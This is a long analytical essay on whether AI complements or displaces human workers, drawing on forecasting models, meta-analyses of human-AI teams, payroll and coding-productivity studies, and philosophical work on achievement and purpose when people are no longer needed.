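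If she knew exactly which evidence she and the AI shared, she could take from the AI only what was new to her, and she would always add something. Amin and colleagues assume that she instead treats the two estimates as independent, a common mistake called "correlation neglect". If both estimates rely on news of the same festival, she counts the festival twice.

The model measures performance by the average squared error:

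person alone = 1/(p + h)

AI alone = 1/(p + a)

team = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

Here p is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h is that of the manager's own evidence, and a is that of the AI's evidence. The second term in the team's error is the penalty for overlap. The thresholds below are for p = h = 1, with the AI's precision given as a multiple of the manager's.

| Share of the AI's evidence that she already has | AI starts to help her above | AI is better alone above |
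|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |

With 60 percent overlap, a weak AI makes her forecasts worse, because it adds little new information and she gives too much weight to the information they share. The two together forecast better than either alone when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and 1.2 times hers. Above that range, the AI does better without her. More overlap narrows the range from both ends. At 75 percent or more, the range disappears, because by the time the AI is precise enough to help her, it does better alone. With 50 percent overlap or less, even a weak AI helps her.

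Training or better software could teach a manager to stop double-counting, and AI developers could build systems that look for what people miss. But these gains may be small once the AI is clearly more accurate than she is. With 60 percent overlap and an AI 1.5 times as precise as the manager, combining their estimates perfectly would reduce the AI's squared error by less than 1 percent.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone eventually outperforms the human-AI team if it keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. But their equations imply that AI alone cannot beat the team until it has more than half of the person's own evidence. A nurse may know a patient mainly from things nobody records, such as how he gets out of bed. She could then keep improving the AI's predictions however many medical records it learned from, at least until the hospital started recording those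 things, for example with cameras.

Overlap is also dangerous when two sources agree. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases, and each wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. If one flags a patient and we don't know the other's opinion, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag him and they use separate evidence, it is 83 percent. But if the AI had learned to read the same X-ray exactly as the doctor does, their agreement would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5 percent. A doctor who thought it was 83 percent might start a dangerous treatment that the patient does not need.

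### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

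| Type of result | Team compared with the better of the person and the AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks might be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

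The biggest factor in whether people added something was whether they or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people did two tasks using the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people working with the AI 69 percent, so they made the AI's results worse. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people working with the AI 90 percent, more than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who supervise AI will tend to become less useful as it overtakes them, even if they stay as skilled.

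The averages may be slightly biased against teams, because each team is compared with the better of two scores, chosen after the experiment, and the better score is more likely to have been helped by luck. A more serious limitation is that in more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about people supervising AI, but much less about the division of labour in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where a machine takes over some steps and the worker concentrates on the rest.

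The same researchers had hoped that generative AI would bring better results, especially in creative work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked at 420 newer papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Teams that divided the work did better, but this may be due to other differences between the experiments.

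These figures are provisional. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, so its results probably apply more to older models than to those of late 2026.

Results in medicine are mixed. Amin and colleagues cite research in which AI advice improved doctors' reading of medical images. They also cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists did not combine the predictions well with what they already knew. Even a more accurate AI can harm a team if its users start trusting it too much. A hospital therefore has to test its own doctors with each new version, because it cannot infer how they will perform together from the AI's score or the doctors' earlier results.

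### What happened to chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their main skill was directing the machines, for example by choosing which positions to examine more deeply.

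People who hope for lasting partnerships with AI often cite that tournament, but chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrides one is much more likely to spoil a good move than to improve a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, leading players now draw almost all their games. Even if a player can still find a slightly better move than the computer, it rarely changes the result. Ferrario and colleagues point out that no team can pass the test against a perfect AI, because a team can't make fewer than zero errors.

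People have an unusually hard time adding to a program's play in chess, because the player and the program can both see the whole board. The amateurs in 2005 contributed a different skill but no private information, and that kind of skill is probably easier for AI to overtake. A translator who knows why her client wants an ambiguous clause in a contract has information the software lacks. Her advantage may last longer than the chess players' did, although an AI agent could also email the client and ask.

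### What accuracy leaves out

Ferrario and colleagues argue that accuracy is only one of the things we want from a person and an AI working together. A team can pass the test of being more accurate than either member alone and still be bad. If a doctor is right 40 percent of the time, an AI 45 percent and the two together 50 percent, they pass, but no patient should rely on them. A good average can also hide worse results for a minority of patients. And because nobody can calculate the team's error until the right answers are known, a doctor can't use the test to decide whether to override the AI in the case in front of her.

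They also want to weigh improvements in accuracy against the time and effort required. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner uses software to compare the voice in a robbery call with a suspect's. She and the software usually agree, so longer consultation would improve the results only slightly. But she would have to document every extra step well enough to defend it in court, and other cases would wait. They propose that an institution decide in advance how much improvement would justify an hour of an expert's time.

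On their account, a record of people and AI doing better together is one piece of evidence that a patient or judge can rely on the team's conclusions. Other evidence includes proper testing, monitoring after each software update, and clear responsibility for mistakes. A person can therefore be useful even if she doesn't make the answers more accurate. She might notice that a hospital is using an AI on children when its developers tested it only on adults, or explain a decision to a patient who wants to challenge it.

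This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. One examiner could audit a system that handles thousands of cases, if she kept enough skill to recognise its mistakes. She could also investigate complaints without the power to override each answer. In the insurance example, letting the supervisor override the AI adds four mistakes in every 100 claims. Customers who knew this might prefer the supervisor to spend her time on appeals.

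### Whether AI can do research without people

The test is harder to apply to research, because there is often no right answer to compare results with. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, dealt with this by taking the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work.

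The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after trials on small or artificial datasets. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their conclusions. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their $3,000 budget.

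These failures suggest that people still add judgment about what is worth publishing and when to start again. A researcher who checked on an agent on the second day might have told it that its dataset was too small. But Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working alone, so their study cannot show how much such advice would have helped.

Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had previously argued that AI will change the world slowly, so the result fits the view they already held. On the other hand, a second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. OpenAI reports better results from its own agents, but on tasks that take a few hours, while a conference paper takes months.

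AI companies also report research in which people did very little. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins for 15 targets with minimal human involvement after the first prompt. Anthropic reports that more than 20 percent of the designs worked overall, ranging from none for some targets to 90 percent for others. It expects that expert designers who guided Claude would get even better results. The company presents this only as an expectation, though giving Claude the same targets with and without an expert would be a fairly easy way to test it.

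### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that scientists first noticed as an unusual repeated DNA sequence and later adapted for editing genes.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic says 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for one odd-looking enzyme. The company says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Outside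 experts called the finding early and incremental, since Anthropic did not know what the system it found does and had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says they had found, more than a year earlier, what Anthropic called Claude's key contribution. They had not published it, but had shared important findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. He fears that Anthropic used those findings to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier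 publication describing the system.

If Anthropic is right, Claude took less than a day to find something that specialists had also found, without drawing on their unpublished work. Mestre suspects that the discovery depended partly on years of human work that the announcement did not mention. His account shows that people had already made the finding, but not that Claude learned it from them. Outsiders would need access to Anthropic's training data to find out whether it did.

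Even on Anthropic's account, people not only wrote a prompt but also chose a family of enzymes likely to be interesting, worked on training Claude in biology, and built a laboratory to test its ideas. In the same announcement, the company says it aims for research in which agents work with people "in every step of the process". Nobody has reported how the agents would have done with a vaguer request, or one from someone who knew no biology, so we can't tell how much the scientists' direction contributed.

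## What employment and productivity data show

Experiments can measure whether a person improves an AI's work, but not whether employers will keep paying for that help. To study that, economists look at payroll records, job advertisements and the output of companies that use AI.

### What each view predicts

| View | Jobs in occupations that use AI | Wages | Labour share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
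| AI mainly complements people | Steady or rising, if customers buy more | Rise | Rises if AI and people are strong complements, otherwise may fall | Rises until the human steps hold it back |
| AI mainly displaces people | Fall, unless pay falls instead | May rise first, then fall | Falls | Rises with fewer human hours |
| AI has changed little so far | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

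These predictions overlap, so some data cannot show which view is right. Labour's share of income is the least useful measure for now. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that it has been declining in advanced economies since the 1980s, and it can fall while wages rise. Rising wages are weak evidence too, because in Korinek and Suh's model they also come before a collapse. Most research so far has looked at employment and output.

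### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely discussed employment figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

The data show no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other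 three. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

About half of this gap is growth that did not happen, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs. Suppose these firms employed 100 young workers in November 2022. About 57 of them had jobs in the two most exposed groups and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so the age group had lost 2 jobs in total, not 19. Exposed jobs had fallen by 6, and would have grown by 6 if they had kept pace.

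A 19 percent gap would also have appeared if employment in exposed jobs had held steady and employment in other jobs had grown by 23 percent. A graduate who gives up on programming and becomes an electrician widens the gap twice, because exposed jobs have one fewer worker and other jobs have one more.

Employers mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Base pay has hardly changed with exposure, though the ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares. Employment might fall while pay holds steady early in a displacement, since employers can stop hiring much faster than they can cut wages. The same pattern would appear if something other than AI had made employers cautious about hiring beginners.

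Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not establish that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations grew unusually fast, rising about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen about 30 points by the same measure. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that fall but not the other 17.

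Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI hurt graduates' prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better.

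The gap is also much larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. The result therefore seems fairly reliable for office-based industries but may not hold for the whole economy. ADP's clients are larger than average, and young people they no longer hire may be finding work at smaller firms.

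### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have mistaken the effects of working from home for those of AI. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they work from home, so a company with remote staff has reason to hire people who already know the job. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do remotely.

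Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work predicted similar falls in the junior share of hiring. By 2025, that share had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations well above average on either measure than in those equally far below average. When they put both measures into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

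The timing fits their explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared. AI was also slow to reach workplaces. Employ America, a research and advocacy group, reports that only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they were using it in September 2023.

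AI is therefore a poor explanation for what happened in 2022. It better explains the years since, because the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, long after offices had moved online.

Bank tellers, bookkeepers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but cannot easily work from home, so jobs like theirs help researchers separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Among such jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, which remote work does not easily explain. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two studies may disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements and defined "junior" by position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues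 used payrolls and defined it by age.

Remote work and AI may have acted together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could read. A study by Schubert, described by Steele and Cruz, found that firms that shifted more towards remote work later mentioned AI in more of their job advertisements. If working from home made it easier to hand tasks to AI, Lambert and Schindler's method would attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. AI has probably contributed to the recent part of the gap, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

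The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for youth unemployment in general, although some jobs that don't require a degree, such as clerical work, are also exposed to AI. Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a national household survey and finds that in more exposed occupations the number of graduates rose while the numbers of workers under 30 and workers without degrees fell. Graduates in these occupations earned more per hour, but their unemployment rate rose by about half a percentage point. Employers seem to have been replacing some workers with others as well as changing how many they employed.

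### Workers and firms that actually use AI

A high exposure score means that AI could do much of a job, even if nobody uses it that way. The Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard instead linked surveys about AI use to official employment records. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that any effect was smaller than 1 percent. This is strong evidence that chatbots did not quickly transform Danish working life. But those two years ended in late 2024, before companies could buy agents that finish long tasks.

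Another study, by Ramp and Revelio Labs, examined nearly 22,000 firms. According to Steele and Cruz, the third that spent the most on AI, about $33 a month per employee, increased their headcount by 10.2 percent in the two years after they began paying for it. Entry-level jobs accounted for most of the growth. Steele and Cruz doubt that such modest spending caused so much hiring. Growing companies buy more software of every kind. Even if AI helped these firms grow, some of their new customers may have come from competitors that then needed fewer staff.

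The clearest early losses were among freelancers, whose clients can stop ordering work without laying anyone off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. AI can thus replace some kinds of freelancers and complement others, but a translator can't quickly become a machine-learning programmer.

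### Twice as much code

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

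The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but some of that rise happened across the company regardless of who was using AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output by about 46 percent. Some of their stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

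The developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in length. The company also did not need fewer people to write code. Its total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number per developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting them. Some of the additional people may have been managers who had previously written little code.

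The company soon had too few people to review the extra code. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company did not reverse changes more often, but the rate of reversals is a crude measure of quality, and some faults take years to appear.

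More code also does not necessarily mean more useful software. According to MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

A lasting human bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose writing code is 36 percent of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, the team can make 30 percent more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could make only 56 percent more. The people who decide what to build and check that it works would then be the scarce input, as we would expect if AI complements human work.

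But the same numbers could also appear if companies haven't yet reorganised around AI. He and colleagues note that computers raised productivity between the 1970s and the 1990s only when firms also changed how they worked and trained people in new skills. In their study, the benefits of AI grew over nine months of use. AI raised output by about 44 percent in newer codebases and by about 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

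The review figures show that a bottleneck may not last. When human review became scarce, the company mostly let software do it instead of finding enough new reviewers to keep up. Human review has also been skipped in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Human review was partly a custom that people dropped when it took too long. Whether they were right to drop it depends on how many faults the software misses.

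The lack of extra downloads could have a different cause. People have only so much time to try new software, so releases could double without anyone using more of it. In that case, limited demand would be holding back the benefits, and neither faster AI nor more human reviewers would help much.

### Why the form of use does not reveal the effect on jobs

AI's effects are hard to see in national figures if only a few companies use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on a Census question that did not change over that period. If AI cut staff by 5 percent at firms with a fifth of all jobs, total employment would fall by only 1 percent, which ordinary growth could easily hide.

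Surveys of workers give very different estimates of AI adoption. Steele and Cruz cite one from 2025 in which 21 percent of American workers used AI for at least some of their work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite others that put adoption close to 50 percent. The figure depends on what counts as use. Counting firms instead of workers gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with 50,000 employees, and it may miss staff who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

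The Anthropic Economic Index matches requests to Claude with the tasks that make up each occupation and classes them as automation, where Claude does the task, or augmentation, where Claude helps a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared several releases of the index, up to April 2026, with the payroll data. Young workers' employment fell more in occupations where people used Claude for automation. Job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 8 to 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' jobs, but workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations with more of it.

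This pattern supports the idea that automation replaces beginners while augmentation helps experienced staff. Experienced workers' employment also grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. But knowing whether AI automates or augments work is not enough to work out its effect on jobs. The customer support assistant augmented workers, yet it let the company do the same work in fewer hours. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one step can make a worker more valuable.

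AI that augments one person's work may also automate someone else's. If a marketing manager builds a website with Claude's help, the index may record her working with AI, but not the web designer she would otherwise have hired. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* finds that occupations with more augmentation are modestly better paid, but this may be because well-paid people have more freedom to choose how they use AI. To find out how AI affects jobs, researchers need to know what the user would have done without it, how much more work customers then ordered, and who did that work.

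### What the data cannot show about AI that does nearly every task

Most of the employment studies compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed. This works only while there are jobs that AI cannot do. If AI and robots could also do electricians' and nurses' work, employment might fall in both groups. The gap between the groups could then shrink, making AI's effect look smaller even as workers in both became worse off.

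Young Americans who could not get a job exposed to AI have also been able to look for less exposed jobs, which were growing in number. This is one reason their total employment has fallen only slightly so far, despite a large gap between more and less exposed occupations. Other jobs might not be available if AI did nearly every task, so scaling up today's losses in proportion to the number of tasks AI can do would be a mistake. The true effect could be much larger, or it could be smaller if people spent enough of their new wealth on services they preferred to get from other people.

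Steady employment today is consistent with both a future in which people always keep some essential tasks and the early years of one in which they don't. Better evidence would come from the steps that currently limit output, such as deciding what to build and checking the results. If AI kept improving and companies still had to hire more people for these steps, that would support lasting complementarity. If companies expanded output without those hires and quality held up, that would support displacement. Displacement would appear in payroll data only after employers had begun to change their hiring, so tests of whether AI can do these steps by itself would probably give an earlier warning.

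## Whether purpose depends on being needed

Payroll data can show whether people keep their jobs, but not whether they miss the work after losing them. A woman who loses her job may miss it even if the state replaces all her income, possibly because nobody depends on her work any more. If purpose requires being needed, no income could fully make up for that loss. If it doesn't, people could live well even if AI did everything better, though they might have to learn how.

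### What makes an achievement yours

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation can deprive people of achievement even when they keep their jobs. They judge an achievement by four things: the value of the outcome, the person's part in bringing it about, the effort or sacrifice it took, and whether she chose to do it. Her part has to involve more than luck, so a lottery winner hasn't achieved her fortune. Years of training count as well as effort on the day. They weigh the four together, so someone forced to run a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, even though she didn't choose to run.

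Suppose a translator used to translate novels herself and now checks an AI's translations.

| What counts towards an achievement | Translating a novel | Checking an AI's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what she produces | A book that new readers can enjoy | A few hundred corrections |
| Her part in it | She chose every sentence | The AI chose most of them |
| What it cost her | A year's work | Two weeks' work |
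| Whether she chose to do it | Yes, if she could afford to refuse | The same |

Danaher and Nyholm call such a loss an "achievement gap". Automation threatens the first three conditions but has little effect on the fourth. They think workers who carry out a machine's instructions lose the most, such as warehouse staff who follow routes planned by software. People who direct machines also lose something, though less. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, could not claim its best moves as their own, because it had worked them out itself.

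Lee met the same problem in March 2026 while using AI rather than competing against it. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes a demonstration in which he talked to a system of AI agents and it built a working Go program in about 20 minutes. He thought the program was probably stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. He said, "Today I basically did nothing technically, yet a functioning program appeared," so although the program may be useful, it is hardly his achievement.

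*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, shares their concern about automation but objects that the idea of an achievement gap rests on several ambiguities. Their claim could mean that some achievements will disappear, which is almost certainly true and has happened with every major machine. It could also mean that people will have fewer achievements overall, which is much harder to show. For example, someone who can't program might spend two years designing an ambitious game that she could never have finished without AI. This example counts against an overall loss only as long as the AI leaves the design to her.

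A mathematician who proves a theorem that an AI has already proved meets most of the conditions. She did the work, it was hard, and she chose to do it. Only the value of the outcome has fallen, and how much depends on the AI's proof. If nobody can follow that proof, as happened with at least one of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, other mathematicians still need hers to understand why the theorem is true. If the AI also wrote the clearest explanation, they don't need hers, but she has still achieved something, just as a climber has when there is a road to the top of the mountain.

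### Work in Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church ties purpose to work more closely than most institutions do. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on AI, the Vatican calls work "part of the meaning of life on this earth". It rejects the idea that technology should increasingly replace human work and says AI should assist human judgment instead. It values work because people use it to grow, build relationships and exchange gifts, and because it gives them a sense of shared responsibility for the world. Responsibility and gifts both involve other people who depend on the worker or benefit from her work, so being needed seems close to the centre of this view.

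The same document says that human lives are valuable whatever they produce. The two claims are consistent because a person's worth and her purpose are different things. A newborn produces nothing, and nobody doubts his worth. In the Vatican's view, someone whose work AI has replaced keeps her dignity but loses something good.

The Vatican released Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and turns people into data points. He signed the encyclical exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that he sees AI as a comparable upheaval for labour.

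Other Catholic writing gives some support to the opposite view. In 1981 John Paul II argued that the value of work comes mainly from the person who does it rather than from what she makes. If so, a machine that makes better tables doesn't reduce the value of a carpenter's work, though people may no longer want her tables. The Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper argued in 1948 that leisure is the basis of culture and that a society which values only usefulness has lost sight of the purpose usefulness serves.

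Raising a child shows both a strength and a weakness of the Catholic view. Suppose an AI could soothe a child, teach him to read and notice an illness better than his parents can. He would still need his parents in particular. Writing about schools, the Vatican says that a teacher's physical presence creates a relationship that AI cannot replicate, and this should be even truer of a parent. AI might therefore take over much of the work of parenting while the parents remained as important as ever. But a child who turned to the AI first whenever he was frightened would need his parents less, even if they still had well-paid jobs. If purpose depends on being needed, then both AI companions and AI workers could threaten it.

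### Superhuman help

Some people who worry about misaligned AI think that a perfectly aligned one could also be a catastrophe. If superhuman agents faithfully did what we wanted, they would make the discoveries and inventions, and we would receive the results. These critics think it matters that people accomplish such things themselves. They would prefer AI that makes human thinking more powerful but has no will of its own. This is close to the extension view, but it describes the AI they want, which may not be the AI that companies are building.

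Hardly anyone makes a great discovery now, and most people live quite happily even though somebody else does everything better. They are needed because they are available locally. A small-town piano teacher still has a purpose despite the concert pianists in Vienna, because her pupils can't take lessons from them. A village doctor is similarly useful, even if there are better doctors in the capital. But the piano teacher's pupils could take lessons from an AI at any hour. The worry about losing purpose to AI is therefore more serious for most people than for the few who hope to make history.

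### Life without necessary work

John Maynard Keynes was more hopeful. In 1930 he predicted that within a hundred years people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. Their "permanent problem" would then be how "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He feared something like a general nervous breakdown at first, because people had long learned to strive and not to enjoy. In his view, losing necessary work would hurt because of our habits, and later generations could grow up with different ones.

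Incomes have grown roughly as Keynes expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. People in the future he imagined would still be needed. A mother who finished her three-hour shift at noon could spend the afternoon teaching her son to swim, and he would need her help. The leisure Keynes imagined included many useful things that only people could do, so he did not have to ask what would happen if machines could do them too.

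The philosopher Bernard Suits took up this question in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defended the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer while the ants store food. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, carrying the ball to the hole would be easiest, but players accept rules against this because they want the activity that the rules make possible. He then imagined a world where machines provide everything people need and computers hold the answers to every scientific question. Someone who built a house by hand there would be playing a game, since he could have had one at the press of a button. So would a scientist who worked out an answer that he could have looked up.

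This describes the mathematician fairly well. If she leaves the AI's proof unread and looks for her own, she has accepted an unnecessary obstacle, like someone doing a crossword when the solution is on the next page. People do crosswords every day without despairing that they are pointless. But her game lacks some of what mathematics used to offer her, because no later result depends on her proof and she already knows the theorem is true. Suits raises this difficulty at the end of the book, where his Grasshopper has a vision of people who learn that their whole lives have been games, conclude that such lives aren't worth living, and vanish.

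Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) welcomes the end of paid work, which he considers bad for most people because employers control too much of their lives and the rewards are badly shared. He compares two futures. In one, people merge with technology to keep up with machines and stay useful. In the other, which he prefers, they give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and to worlds they invent. He calls this a "Virtual Utopia", though it need not involve headsets. The skill, friendships and courage are real even though the stakes are invented. This view is consistent with his worry about achievement at work, because a person with fewer achievements in her job might find better ones elsewhere. But he and Nyholm admit that automation may open achievement gaps outside the workplace too.

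Games are a poor model for raising a child. A golfer may refuse a better way to move the ball because she alone bears the consequences. A father who refused an AI's better diagnosis of his daughter's fever because he wanted the challenge of working it out would wrong her. Much of what people find most meaningful is done for somebody else's benefit, and in such cases they are not free to make the task harder for its own sake. Danaher's preferred future gives people plenty to do for themselves, but it is less clear what they could do for one another.

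Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) presents the most extreme form of this problem. He distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which nobody needs people's paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which hardly any human effort has a practical point. A rich retired woman today doesn't need a job, but she still has to exercise to stay fit and practise to play the piano, and she chooses her own furniture because nobody else knows her taste as well. In a world of deep redundancy, a pill would keep her fit, a machine could give her the skill directly, and AI would choose furniture she liked better than her own choices. The usual advice to people who lose their jobs, to take up a hobby or improve themselves, would help much less.

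Bostrom thinks such a life could still contain great pleasure, beauty, and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also give one another purposes. If a boy wants his father to tell him a bedtime story, an AI that tells better stories cannot satisfy the wish, because part of what he wants is for his father to tell it. The AI might imitate the father's voice perfectly, but that would deceive the boy. Purpose of this kind survives any amount of technical progress, as long as people still care who does things for them. It is also a way of being needed, so Bostrom's best examples suggest that people could live without being useful more easily than without mattering to anyone.

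### What people lose when they lose work

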